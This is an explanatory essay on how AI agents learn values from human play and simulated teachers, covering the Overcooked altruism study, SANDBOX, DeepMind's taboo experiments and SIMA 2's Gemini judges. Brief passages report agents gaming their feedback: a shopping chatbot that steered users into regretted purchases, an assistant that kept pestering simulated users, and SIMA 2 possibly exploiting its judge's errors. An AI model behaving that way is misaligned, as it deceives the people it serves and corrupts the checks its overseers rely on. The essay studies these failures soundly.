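Of the 300 participants, all adults living in the United States, 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each received $2 for about ten minutes, regardless of how many soups they made. Earlier research had described Latino Americans as more collectivist, meaning they tend to give more weight to the welfare of the group, so the researchers expected the Latino participants to share more.

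### How much the groups differed

In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The standard deviations within the groups, 0.28 and 0.21 respectively, were much larger than the gap between the averages. An earlier version of the paper, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), reports that gap as 0.40 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If sharing had followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Latino participant would have shared more than a randomly chosen White participant about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups had been identical. Gender, age, ethnicity and politics together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing.

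Men shared more than women, and this effect was about twice as large as the difference between the ethnic groups. Because men made up 48% of the Latino group but only 22% of the White group, gender alone would produce a gap about half as large as the group difference (0.26 × 2 ≈ 0.5). The Latino participants still shared significantly more after the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics, but the agents learned from the recordings without this correction.

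Participants whom the other chef had helped in the second round roughly doubled their sharing in the third, while those who had received no help hardly changed. The reported effect size for the change between the two rounds was *d* = 0.28. The difference between Latino and White participants was statistically significant only in the first round, the one the researchers used for training. If one minute of help can change people's sharing this much, a single 60-second round is rather weak evidence of a lasting standard of generosity.

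### From choices to a weight

Suppose a player has an item that is worth 1 point if they keep it and 2 points to the other player if they give it away. Let *w* be how much the player cares about the other's points compared with their own. Giving is then worth 2*w* to the player and keeping is worth 1. If people usually but not always choose the better option, as in Jeon, Milli and Dragan's formula, then

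P(give) = exp(2*w*) / [exp(2*w*) + exp(1)]

An observer who has counted how often the player gives can solve this for *w*:

*w* = ½ × (1 + ln[P(give) / P(keep)])

| How often the player gives | Inferred *w* |
|---|---|
| 27% | 0 |
| 40% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.70 |

Someone who gives 60% of the time therefore seems to value two points for the other player as much as about 1.4 points of their own. A player who doesn't care about the other player still gives 27% of the time, because the formula allows for mistakes. Telling mistakes apart from goals is a separate problem.

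The calculation also assumes that the observer knows what the item is worth to the player. If the player cares little about the score, and keeping the item is worth only half a point to them, giving it away 40% of the time implies a *w* of just 0.05. A player who is indifferent to winning can therefore look generous. This could have happened in the Overcooked study, where nobody earned money for soup. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a payout may have increased the difference between the groups.

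Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) study a general version of this problem in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*. They prove that, under certain conditions, an observer can separate people's own wants from their concern for others by watching each person in at least two different groups. In the example, the player could meet a second partner, to whom the item is worth 4 points. A player with a *w* of 0.30 who values the item at 1 point would give it to this partner 55% of the time. A player with a *w* of 0.05 who values it at half a point would do so 42% of the time, although both gave equally often to the first partner.

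They tested the idea in an Overcooked-like kitchen with three simulated chefs, who worked in pairs. Learning from all three pairings, rather than from the same amount of play by a single pair, cut the error in the estimated altruism from 0.076 to 0.008, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. The error in the estimates of the chefs' own wants fell even further, from 0.225 to 0.016. In the Washington experiment, every participant had the same kind of partner in the first round, so the training data did not include play with different kinds of partners.

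### How the agents learned

The researchers could not use the simple formula directly, because sharing an onion takes a series of movements instead of one choice. They cut the first round into 2,958 short recordings, each starting when a player picks up an onion and ending when the player puts it in the pot or on the bridge. Only 476 of these (16%) end at the bridge.

They then used inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward that would lead an agent to behave like the people in the recordings:

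1. A small neural network assigns a reward to each situation, using 18 numbers that describe it. These include the chef's position, the onions in the pot, and whether the other chef is holding an onion.
2. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise that reward.
3. The program compares how often the agent and the people get into each situation.
4. It raises the reward for situations that people reach more often than the agent does, lowers it for those they reach less often, and repeats the process.

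For example, if people end up at the bridge in 20 of 100 recordings and the agent does so in only 5, the reward for being there goes up.

The researchers trained one reward function on the Latino participants' recordings and another on the White participants'. For comparison, they trained a third on behaviour that always involved sharing and a fourth on behaviour that never did. They measured generosity with a *sharing ratio*, the average reward along a path to the bridge divided by the average reward along a path to the pot. The agent trained on Latino participants had a higher ratio than the one trained on White participants, and both ratios fell between those of the always-sharing and never-sharing agents.

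They also extracted weights for particular features, scaled so that onions in the chef's own pot count as 1:

| Source of the training data | Weight on the other chef having an onion |
|---|---|
| Behaviour with no sharing | 0 |
| White participants | 0.08 |
| Latino participants | 0.27 |
| Behaviour that always involved sharing | 1 |

The Latino weight is more than three times the White weight, though the Latino participants shared only about 1.7 times as many onions as the White participants. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but anyone who saw only the weights would probably think the groups differed more than they did. The weight also measures giving only indirectly, because a recording ends when the player puts the onion down, before the other chef can pick it up. Any onion the other chef holds during a recording must have come from an earlier gift or from that chef's own store.

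### New kitchens and a donation game

The researchers first tested the two reward functions in six new kitchen layouts without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two, and about the same number in one. The Latino sharing ratio was higher in every layout, so the difference did not depend on one particular layout. The result is weaker evidence about the two groups, because all the comparisons use the same pair of reward functions. Training several agents on random halves of a single group would show how large a difference can arise by chance.

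The second test was a game about money called "Keep or Donate". At each of 100 steps, the agent could keep its savings or give 1 unit to a poorer agent. Both had expenses of 1 or 2 units a step. The agent's salary averaged about 1.25 units a step, barely enough to cover its expenses, and the poorer agent's averaged about 0.25. The agent lost a point whenever its balance reached zero. The rest of its reward came from the kitchen weights, with the weight for "other agent has onion" now applied to "other agent has the resource", and the weight for "onions in pot" to "I have the resource".

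The agent with the Latino weights donated more often than the one with the White weights, including when the researchers changed the game's length and expenses. Both agents tended to donate when they had plenty and the other player had run out.

Much of this result follows from the set-up. A donated unit keeps the poorer agent from running out of money for roughly one more step, which is worth 0.27 points to one agent and 0.08 to the other. If the donor later runs out for a step because of the gift, it loses 2 points, one it would have earned for having money and one as a penalty for having none. Donating is therefore worthwhile if the chance of this happening is below about 13% for the first agent and 4% for the second. An agent with a larger weight would accept more risk.

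The difficult part of transferring altruism from onions to money is recognising that both situations involve a resource someone else needs. The researchers state that they made this connection by hand. They matched "I have the resource" to onions in a pot, though their list of features also included whether the agent was holding an onion, which looks like a more natural match. The agents might have behaved differently with a different match.

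The human participants did not play the donation game, so nobody knows whether the Latino participants would have donated more. Oliveira and colleagues want future research to check this, and accept that a mismatch would mean the agents had learned the culture wrongly. They cite a study in which Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. People's generosity in Overcooked may therefore be a poor predictor of their generosity with money.

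### The comparison with children

The researchers compare their method to the way children absorb values. Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist and co-author, told the University of Washington that parents model sharing and caring instead of drilling a task, so values are "more 'caught' than 'taught'". The team took inspiration from earlier research at the university, which found that 19-month-olds from Latino and Asian households were more prone to altruism than other children.

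The experiment supports part of the comparison. The difference between the agents came from what people did, and nobody told the agents to be generous or praised them for it. The participants were also not trying to teach, unlike the people who trained Sophie or marked recordings for DeepMind.

But the researchers did much of the work that a child does alone. They decided that the other chef's onions were worth noticing, and they connected onions with money. A child who learns to share food may share a toy without anyone explaining the link. Children also take part in family life and see how people react, whereas the agents learned from about ten short recordings per participant, without interacting with anyone.

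Human participants shared more after receiving help. This is the clearest example of people "catching" generosity, although some may just have been returning a favour. The agents were not tested for this effect.

### What a value means and how much it counts

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) separate two tasks that the Overcooked experiment combines. *Value grounding* is learning what a value means in a particular setting, such as which routes count as sustainable. *Value system identification* is learning how much weight a particular person gives each value.

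Their example is a driver choosing between a short route through the city and a longer one on the highway. The scores are negative because they represent costs:

| Route | Efficiency (time) | Sustainability (fuel) | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The first two columns of numbers give the meaning of the values, and the doubling is the weight this driver gives efficiency. The driver takes the slower highway even though efficiency matters more to them, because it saves a lot of fuel. They would choose the city only if efficiency mattered more than about 2.7 times as much to them as sustainability. An observer who didn't know how each route scored could easily conclude that the driver cared little about time.

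The method learns what each value means from people who compare examples and rate how much better one serves that value than the other. It learns the weights through inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the combination that best explains what a person does. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated firefighters, who had to balance professional caution against saving lives, and on simulated drivers in part of Shanghai's road network.

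The method reproduced the drivers' routes almost perfectly but sometimes inferred the wrong weights for their values. One driver gave efficiency two-thirds of the weight, comfort one-third and sustainability none, but the method inferred 0.45 for efficiency, 0.41 for comfort and 0.15 for sustainability. Both sets of weights led to much the same routes because faster roads also tended to use less fuel. The error would matter only if the situation changed, for instance if a fast road wasted fuel.

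In the Overcooked study, the researchers defined altruism themselves, by treating putting an onion on the bridge as the altruistic act. The agents learned something closer to how much weight people gave to altruism. But people may also differ about what a value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that fairness can mean balanced give and take in one context and an equal distribution of work in another. A participant who believed in equal work would help the chef in the worse kitchen from the start, while one who believed in give and take might wait to receive help before sharing. Both could care deeply about fairness, but the second would look selfish in the first round, the only one the agents learned from.

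Their own method assumes that everyone in a society understands each value in roughly the same way, and they warn that this may not be true in multicultural societies. Anyone comparing two cultural groups would need to check this assumption. The method for sequences of decisions has been tested only on simulated people.

### What a group average hides

Oliveira and colleagues state that each agent learned from the average behaviour of its group. In the earlier example, suppose half of a group give the item away 60% of the time and the other half 20%. The average is 40%, so an agent would infer a *w* of 0.30, which matches no one in the group. The first half actually have a weight of 0.70, and the second half have a weight of −0.19, which means they would rather the other player had less.

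The difference between the groups is also too small (*d* = 0.40) for someone's ethnic group to predict well how much they will share. An agent that expected generosity from every Latino user and self-interest from every White one would be stereotyping them, even if the group averages were accurate. Cobot's designers avoided a similar problem by giving each resident a separate learner, but that requires enough data about each person.

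A compromise is to group people by the choices they make. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) proposes an algorithm that learns several value systems and assigns people to them, because a single system can misrepresent the diversity within a society. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning. In its model, a society shares one meaning for each value, and each person is assigned to one of several sets of preferences built on those meanings. In Overcooked, this approach might put generous players from both ethnic groups in the same cluster. It would fit the data better than two ethnic averages, though people within a cluster would still differ.

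### Whether to copy what people do

Even a perfect description of how a group behaves does not establish whether an agent should behave that way. Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, told the University of Washington that developers should not hard-code a universal set of values, because each culture has its own. Rao expects the method to scale with more data and greater variety, and suggests that a company could tune a model to a culture before releasing it in that culture.

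The researchers acknowledge that an agent learning generosity from the people around it could also learn to discriminate, as children do. They reply that developers could filter what the agent learns from and monitor what it does, blocking behaviour that breaks the law or the principles of the society it operates in. This is a reasonable safeguard, but it still depends on people choosing some values and stating them explicitly, because the principles can't come from the same average behaviour that the filter is meant to correct.

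Villin and Dimitrakakis offer an alternative to copying. Their simulated chefs were slightly antisocial, and would give up a little of their own reward to make a colleague worse off. The method separated each chef's goals from how it treated others, so the researchers could build a partner that took those goals into account but was as altruistic as they chose. When they raised the partner's altruism, the human-like chef it worked with did better. A rival method did not separate the two properly. Making its partner more altruistic brought no benefit and sometimes did harm, because the method had estimated the colleague's goals wrongly.

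This approach assumes that a person is equally altruistic towards everyone, which fits poorly with participants who shared more after someone had helped them. The designer must also decide how altruistic the agent should be, because recordings of people playing cannot settle that.

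## Replacing human teachers with simulated people and models

The Overcooked agents learned from 300 people, and covering more groups, situations and values in the same way would take far more people. Human time has limited most of the other experiments too. Cobot received little feedback, and DeepMind's raters had to mark a huge number of recordings.

Testing also takes a lot of time. For SIMA, a later DeepMind agent that plays commercial video games, usually five judges rated each recording, and each judge had played the game for at least 16 hours. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) call this their most general way of testing and also "the slowest and most expensive". With five judges per recording, testing one attempt at each of their 1,485 tasks would require more than 7,000 ratings for every new version of the agent.

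Researchers have therefore tried to replace people with programs, both as the agent's companions and as its judges. Cannell's simbox would use simulated companions but keep human judges. In the Playhouse, setter agents took over some of the companions' role and a discriminator did some of the judging. Other researchers have let programs do most or all of the teaching.

### A hundred simulated neighbours

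People learn norms partly by saying something, seeing how others react and adjusting. Liu, Yang and colleagues argue in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (2024) that language models miss this because they train alone. To supply the reactions, the researchers built SANDBOX, a simulated society on a 10 × 10 grid with a language-model agent in each square. It is a very bare virtual world in which the agents only discuss questions and the grid determines which agents are near each other.

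The researchers took 9,662 questions from a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. One asks how to steal from a cash register without getting caught. Each discussion has four steps:

1. An agent looks up its own earlier answer to the most similar question and drafts a new answer consistent with it.
2. Some of its neighbours rate the draft from 1 to 7 and explain their ratings.
3. The agent revises the draft in light of the comments and stores the result in its memory.
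4. An observer, ChatGPT without any memory, rates the answer before and after the revision. It gives one rating for how well the answer fits social values and another for how engaging it is.

Liu and colleagues ran three such societies, using different OpenAI models. They then used the recorded discussions to train a much smaller model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA that could already follow instructions. In this training method, which they call Stable Alignment, the model first learns to produce the highly rated answers and avoid the others. Next, it learns to write comments like those of the neighbours. Finally, it learns to criticise a bad answer to a question and write a better one.

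In the first and last stages, training minimises

J = J_best + λ × Σ max(0, J_best − Jᵢ + M × (r_best − rᵢ))

J_best is the behavioural-cloning penalty for the highest-rated answer to a question. This penalty is low if the model is likely to give that answer. Jᵢ is the penalty for one of the other answers, the r's are the ratings, and λ and M are constants. The researchers recommend setting λ to 0.2.

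Suppose the best answer has a rating of 7 and a penalty of 1.0, another has a rating of 3 and a penalty of 1.5, and M is 0.25. The term for the worse answer is then 1.0 − 1.5 + 0.25 × 4 = 0.5, so training makes that answer less likely until its penalty is 1.0 higher than the best answer's. If its rating had been 6, the required gap would have been only 0.25, which the current gap of 0.5 already exceeds. The model therefore learns to avoid the lowest-rated answers most strongly. It learns directly from the ratings, without a separate reward model.

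### What the society contributed

Liu and colleagues compared several training methods on the same data from SANDBOX. In the table, the scores out of 10 are people's ratings, and the percentages show how often the model preferred the moral action in a short story or the true answer to a question.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Questions with a bad answer attached | Moral choices | True answers |
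|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on SANDBOX | 5.49 | 2.52 | 40% | 30% |
| Imitation of good answers only | 6.31 | 3.49 | 47% | 34% |
| Direct preference optimisation, a standard method that learns from comparisons | 6.54 | 5.83 | 63% | 36% |
| Stable Alignment | 7.35 | 8.23 | 78% | 53% |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 | 84% | 60% |

These were strong results for such a small model. All the models in the table are long out of date, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing the training methods. The largest gain was on questions with a bad answer attached, but the last stage of Stable Alignment trained the model on almost exactly that format. Without that stage, the score was 6.59, so the gain is weaker evidence of general resistance to manipulation than it looks.

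The researchers also ran a simulation with a single agent, which had no neighbours to comment on its answers. A model trained on those answers scored 7.22 on ordinary questions, so nearly all of the improvement on those questions came without a society. The neighbours mattered more on a test designed to provoke toxic replies, where higher scores are better. The untrained model scored 10.6, the model taught by a single agent scored 11.5, and the model taught by the society scored 13.7.

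The researchers chose in advance the values that the neighbours applied. In the prompt for rating an answer against "shared social values", they specified that the answer should be harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful. Discussion helped the agents apply this standard but did not determine it. The researchers also gave the same list to the people who compared the trained models. Those people's verdicts show that the model met the researchers' standard, but are weaker evidence about whether the standard matches what people care about.

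Liu and colleagues acknowledge that publicly available language models may reflect mainstream judgements and miss those of under-represented groups. SANDBOX also treats norms as fixed, although real norms change.

Later experiments with other training methods show how simulated people can mislead a learner. One assistant learned to keep asking a simulated user if there was anything to add. When researchers tested a shopping chatbot trained on a language model's immediate ratings, the real people who used it often regretted their purchases.

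### A pointless rule that helps agents learn a useful one

SANDBOX's agents had their standard written into a prompt. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind experiment in which agents without language had to learn to follow rules by being punished for breaking them. The aim was to study how societies come to uphold norms. No people took part as teachers or players.

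*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, describes agents that move around a grid and earn 4 points for every berry they eat. The berries come in 24 colours, one of which is poisonous. The poison takes effect 100 steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, after which each berry is worth only 1 point. By then the agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which one caused the harm.

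Agents can also fire a "punishing beam" at each other. The researchers trained separate groups under three sets of rules:

- no taboos
- a taboo on the poisonous berry
- taboos on the poisonous berry and on one harmless berry

An agent that eats a taboo berry changes colour, which the other agents can see but it can't. An agent hit by the beam loses 35 points. The agent that fired gains 15 if its target had broken a taboo and loses 20 if it had not. Punishing therefore gains points on average only if the target is guilty more than 20/35, or about 57%, of the time. Eating a taboo berry worth 4 points loses points on average once the chance of punishment exceeds 4/35, or about 11%.

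The taboo on the poisonous berry helped agents learn to avoid it, because punishment came much sooner than the poison's effects. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* reports that adding the pointless taboo improved the group's overall returns further. The researchers' explanation is that it gave agents more practice at punishing, which is hard to learn from scratch because an agent has to recognise an offender, get into position and aim. If all colours are equally common, an agent that eats at random breaks a taboo once in every 24 berries with one taboo and once in every 12 with two, so the others get twice as many chances to learn. What they learn from enforcing the pointless taboo also helps them enforce the useful one.

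The extra rule lowers the group's total score because each correct punishment takes 35 points from one agent and gives only 15 to another. The earlier version of the paper reports better outcomes in the middle stages of learning, which makes sense if agents that already know how to enforce rules gain little from further practice.

People can also lose track of why a rule exists. In the experiments in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, participants passed advice along a chain. The first participants learned only that something, such as eating poisonous berries, was inadvisable. Later participants increasingly left out the explanation and simply said not to do it. By the fourth generation, participants concluded that it was forbidden and that anyone who did it would be punished.

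DeepMind's agents could tell a useful rule from a pointless one only by discovering the poison for themselves, because breaking either rule changed an agent's colour in the same way and carried the same penalty. The researchers wrote the rules and the reward for enforcing them into the world. They did not test a harmful rule, but nothing in the set-up would have prevented agents from learning one. If helping a poisoned neighbour had been taboo, the same rewards would presumably have taught the agents to punish those that helped.

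A simulated society can therefore be an efficient way to teach rules, but it teaches bad rules as readily as good ones. Its designers have to choose the right rules in advance, though these are much of what they would hope to learn from people. The agents in this experiment also complied because they lost points for breaking a taboo. Such an agent has learned the norm but has no reason to follow it when it can't be punished.

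Agents can also learn norms without punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents inferred a group's rules by watching how its experienced members behaved. They learned the rules quickly and maintained them as members came and went. They also settled on shared norms when the group started with none. No person chose these norms, so someone would still have to check whether people would approve of them. The paper also leaves open why an agent would want to follow the rules it learns.

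### SIMA: learning from people who play video games

Commercial games offer much richer worlds than a grid of berries, and people already know how to play them. DeepMind trained SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) on human play in more than ten 3D worlds, including the Playhouse and games such as *No Man's Sky*, a planet-exploration game, and *Valheim*, a survival game based on Norse mythology. The aim was for SIMA to follow instructions rather than achieve high scores (Google DeepMind, 2024).

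Some of the recordings came from pairs of setters and solvers, as in the Playhouse. In others, people played alone and someone added the instructions afterwards. SIMA learned mostly by behavioural cloning and focused on tasks that take less than about ten seconds. *SIMA 2*, the announcement of its successor, reports that the original SIMA had more than 600 skills, such as climbing a ladder or opening a map.

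Game worlds often suggest what to do next, and an agent can do well by following the suggestion and ignoring the instruction. If there is a carrot on a chopping board next to a knife, the agent hardly needs to be told to cut it. Abi Raad and colleagues therefore calculated each action's score both with and without the instruction, and exaggerated the difference:

score = score with instruction + λ × (score with instruction − score without)

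If turning left scores 2.0 with the instruction and 1.2 without it, and λ is 1.5, the final score is 2.0 + 1.5 × (2.0 − 1.2) = 3.2. This makes the agent respond more to what the user asks, but gives less weight to what players tend to do unprompted, which is where any good manners in the recordings would probably show up.

The recordings also reflect the games' own standards of conduct. Most quests in *Goat Simulator 3* involve causing havoc as a goat, and players in *Teardown* carry out heists. Abi Raad and colleagues list the risk that an agent will pick up violent behaviour or stereotypes from games, and they excluded games whose content crossed "red lines" they had agreed with DeepMind's ethics and safety teams. As with the taboos on berries, people had to decide what the agent should learn from the world before it started learning.

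### SIMA 2: a Gemini model as teacher

SIMA 2 is built on a small version of Google's Gemini model. It can discuss a task with the user, explain its plans and work out that a house "colored like a ripe tomato" is the red one. Most of its training data by volume still came from people. Learning from text and images was not enough to make the Gemini models competent players. Without training on gameplay, the small model succeeded at only 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks, and a larger one at 7.0%.

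*SIMA 2* reports that the new agent roughly doubled the first SIMA's success rate and came close to the rate of experienced human players. It also did better in games it had not trained on. Of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, it completed at least some tasks in 26, compared with two for its predecessor. Julian Togelius of New York University called the result interesting and described playing in real time from images alone as "hard mode" in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

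Human demonstrations of every new game would be expensive, so DeepMind used Gemini models as teachers instead. One Gemini model uses the current state of the game to set a task that the agent, SIMA 2, can probably complete. Another scores a recording of SIMA 2's attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts. The model that sets the tasks can also identify the agent's weaknesses and give it more practice in those areas.

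The scoring rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. DeepMind adjusted the rubric until its scores agreed with people's choices between pairs of recordings, so people still set the standard through a small set of comparisons made in advance.

DeepMind tried this in *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not seen before. The agent initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. After several rounds of training, it passed the success threshold on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience. But the scores came from the same kind of Gemini judge that supplied the training reward. If that judge made systematic mistakes, the agent could have raised its score by learning to exploit them.

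Another test provides better evidence, because progress through a game depends on the game's rules and can't be achieved just by looking good to a judge. DeepMind had Gemini set the agent's practice tasks as well, and then people instructed the trained agent to work through the game. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The agent also improved by practising in photorealistic city scenes generated by Genie 3, DeepMind's world-generating model, and most of its scores in natural landscapes then rose too.

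These results are about skill and obedience, and the rubric might even penalise consideration for others. An agent that walked around a neighbour's crops to reach the berries would take extra steps, and a judge looking for unnecessary actions could mark it down unless the judge recognised the reason for the detour.

In early November 2026, Google DeepMind's website still presented SIMA 2 as the current version of SIMA. The most closely related release of 2026 is a new world generator. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) reports that it produces interactive worlds with sound, more advanced physics and natural human motion, and that Gemini models can steer what happens in them. This could give agents more places to practise and more lifelike characters, but somebody would still have to decide how those characters should react to an agent's behaviour.

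### Whose values a simulated teacher passes on

A model can be a useful judge without caring about people, as long as it correctly predicts what they would approve of. The practical difference between a simulated teacher that has human values and one that has only a summary of them depends on how accurate the summary is and in which cases it fails. Gemini can probably recognise whether a campfire is out, and people would rarely dispute its judgement. They disagree much more about what is fair, and a model that gives a single score has to favour one view or hide the disagreement.

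Such a teacher can't add information about people's values that it doesn't already have. Let V be what people value, T the trained teacher and F the feedback it gives. If nobody adds anything after the teacher's own training, then

I(V; F) ≤ I(V; T)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose people in a particular town think it rude to refuse a cup of tea, and the teacher's training contained no trace of this. A million of its ratings won't reveal the custom. The teacher can still help an agent get better at acting on what the teacher does know. Gemini could judge whether SIMA 2 had gathered the berries, although Gemini itself could barely play.

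Adding simulated judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If five judges are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, their majority verdict is wrong about 6% of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, the verdict is still wrong 20% of the time. The agents in each SANDBOX society ran on the same language model, and the prompt distinguished them only by a number and their past answers, so a hundred of them were probably much less informative than a hundred people.

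Researchers can check some of a simulated teacher's judgments without people. A program can verify that a shelter exists, and a model from another company may catch errors that the teacher misses. Researchers can also change an irrelevant detail, such as a character's name, and see whether the teacher's verdict changes. These checks can expose an unreliable teacher, but a teacher that passes them all could still be consistently wrong about what people want.

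To find out how often the teacher is wrong, researchers have to ask people, though they may not need to ask very often. If people check 300 randomly chosen verdicts and agree with every one, researchers can be about 95% confident that the teacher is wrong less than 1% of the time, because a teacher with a 1% error rate would get through 300 checks without an error only 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% of the time. SANDBOX produced 169,000 training examples, so checking 300 would take a small fraction of the work of labelling them all. Real samples would rarely show complete agreement, since people also disagree with each other.

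Checking once at the start would not be enough, because training can lead an agent to exploit errors that were rare in the original sample. People would need to check again after each round of training, as they did with the Playhouse agent's towers. They would also need to use their own ideas of good conduct. If researchers give them the same definition they gave the model, as Liu and colleagues did, people can report whether an answer fits the definition but not whether the definition leaves something out.

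## What ordinary play leaves out or distorts

People who check a simulated teacher's verdicts supply evidence about human values that the teacher lacks. Recordings of people playing provide weaker evidence, because a game affects who takes part, how they behave and which choices they face. Even a complete record of what someone did would not be enough to determine what they wanted.

### The same conduct fits many goals

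In the Overcooked example, a player who gave an item away 60% of the time seemed to put a weight of 0.70 on the other player's points. That figure depends on how consistently the observer thinks the player chooses. In Jeon, Milli and Dragan's formula, β measures consistency, and the inferred weight is

*w* = ½ × (1 + ln[P(give) / P(keep)] / β)

The original calculation took β to be 1. An observer who thinks the player is twice as consistent gets a different weight from the same behaviour, and so does one who thinks the player tends to pick the option they like less:

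| Assumed β | Inferred *w* | Predicted giving if the item were worth 4 points to the other player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 94% |
| −1 | 0.30 | 45% |

The difference between a weight of 0.70 and 0.60 on another's gain can change what an agent does. Suppose the agent can give up 1 point so that someone else gains 1.5. At 0.70 the gift is worth 1.05 points to the agent, so it gives, but at 0.60 the gift is worth only 0.90, so it doesn't.

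As the last column shows, watching the player make a different choice would separate these three explanations, but only if the player is equally consistent in both situations. Real people get tired, hurry, and misjudge some things more than others.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption of equal consistency. They describe a person as a reward plus a *planner*, which is whatever turns the person's goals into actions, biases included. They then suppose that an agent already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, any reward at all fits the behaviour if the agent pairs it with a suitable planner. Three absurd explanations, for instance, fit everybody:

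- The person wants nothing and would act this way whatever their goals were.
- The person wants to perform exactly the actions they do perform, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always fails.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that this preference doesn't help here. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, and the three absurd ones add only a few lines of code to a description of that behaviour. A sensible explanation has to add much more, such as how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from participants' social security numbers affected how much the participants would pay for goods, and the effect seemed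 stronger for chocolate than for wine.

An agent that relies on simplicity also can't tell a person's goal from its opposite. If we reverse every reward in a sensible explanation and have the planner aim for the lowest total instead of the highest, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. The agent could therefore conclude that a person wants whatever they most want to avoid.

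Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about absurd and reversed explanations, given a reasonable choice of programming language. They argue that sensible explanations are more complex but do not prove it, because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible".

A driving experiment shows how a mistake can look like a preference. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, describes a study in which drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility. More than a third of the drivers failed to avoid five pedestrians even when the other path was empty. An agent that treated every action as a deliberate choice would infer that these drivers preferred hitting five people to hitting nobody.

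Human readers don't draw that conclusion, because they assume that drivers would rather not hit anyone and that people in a hurry make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and propose them as the solution. People constantly judge each other's goals and errors, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Researchers could build the same assumptions into an agent.

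One useful assumption is that people usually mean what they say. It lets an agent treat a driver's "I didn't see them" as evidence of a mistake, and a player's apology as evidence that they didn't mean to take the last onion. Without this assumption, speech is just more behaviour to explain. An agent should therefore learn more about players' goals in worlds where they talk than from silent recordings. Language models have probably picked up many such assumptions about people from text, along with people's disagreements about them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An agent's assumptions about people therefore limit how well it can learn their goals from play.

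### Conduct inside and outside a game

Players often do things in a game that they would condemn elsewhere, without breaking any rule. In the online game Pardus, players trade, make friends and fight. *Emergence of Good Conduct, Scaling and Zipf Laws in Human Behavioral Sequences* (Thurner, Szell and Sinatra, 2012) followed the 1,758 most active players in one of the game's universes over 1,238 days. These players carried out 558,905 attacks and 393,250 trades. Hostile acts, which also included naming enemies and ending friendships, made up 57% of their actions toward each other, excluding messages.

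The hostile share falls to about 10% when messages are included, because the players sent 5.6 million messages. An agent could learn from the same records that people are mostly aggressive or mostly friendly, depending on what its designers counted. The labels are also debatable. Thurner and colleagues class placing a bounty on another player as hostile, but they describe it as punishment too, and some bounties may have upheld a norm.

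Players in Pardus were more likely to act well just after someone had treated them well, and much more likely to turn hostile after a hostile act toward them. Those who were often hostile tended to stop playing sooner. An agent that learned these patterns would know something about reciprocity in Pardus, but it might also learn to attack whenever somebody attacked it.

Games don't seem to make everyone more aggressive by the same amount, so no single correction is likely to turn conduct in a game into conduct outside it. *On the connection between real-world circumstances and online player behaviour* (Belaza, Ryckebusch and colleagues, 2020) studied EVE Online, a space game with over half a million players, and compared players' average behaviour in 106 countries with indexes of violence and terrorism. Players from more violent countries destroyed more ships controlled by the game but were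 less aggressive towards other players. The researchers suggest that fighting other players works as a safety valve, though country averages can't show why any individual fights.

Part of the difference comes from the stakes. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people £20 each and told them that another volunteer was about to receive 20 electric shocks. For each shock, they could spend part of £1 to weaken it or the full £1 to prevent it. They could keep whatever was left, multiplied at random by up to ten. After each decision, they watched a film of the volunteer's hand reacting, which they believed was live.

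The people who faced the real situation kept an average of £12.52. Another 26 people only imagined it, and said they would keep an average of £1.53. Everyone in the first group kept some money, while only 7% of the second group said they would. Of 88 people surveyed beforehand, 74% wrongly expected real stakes to make participants more careful of each other.

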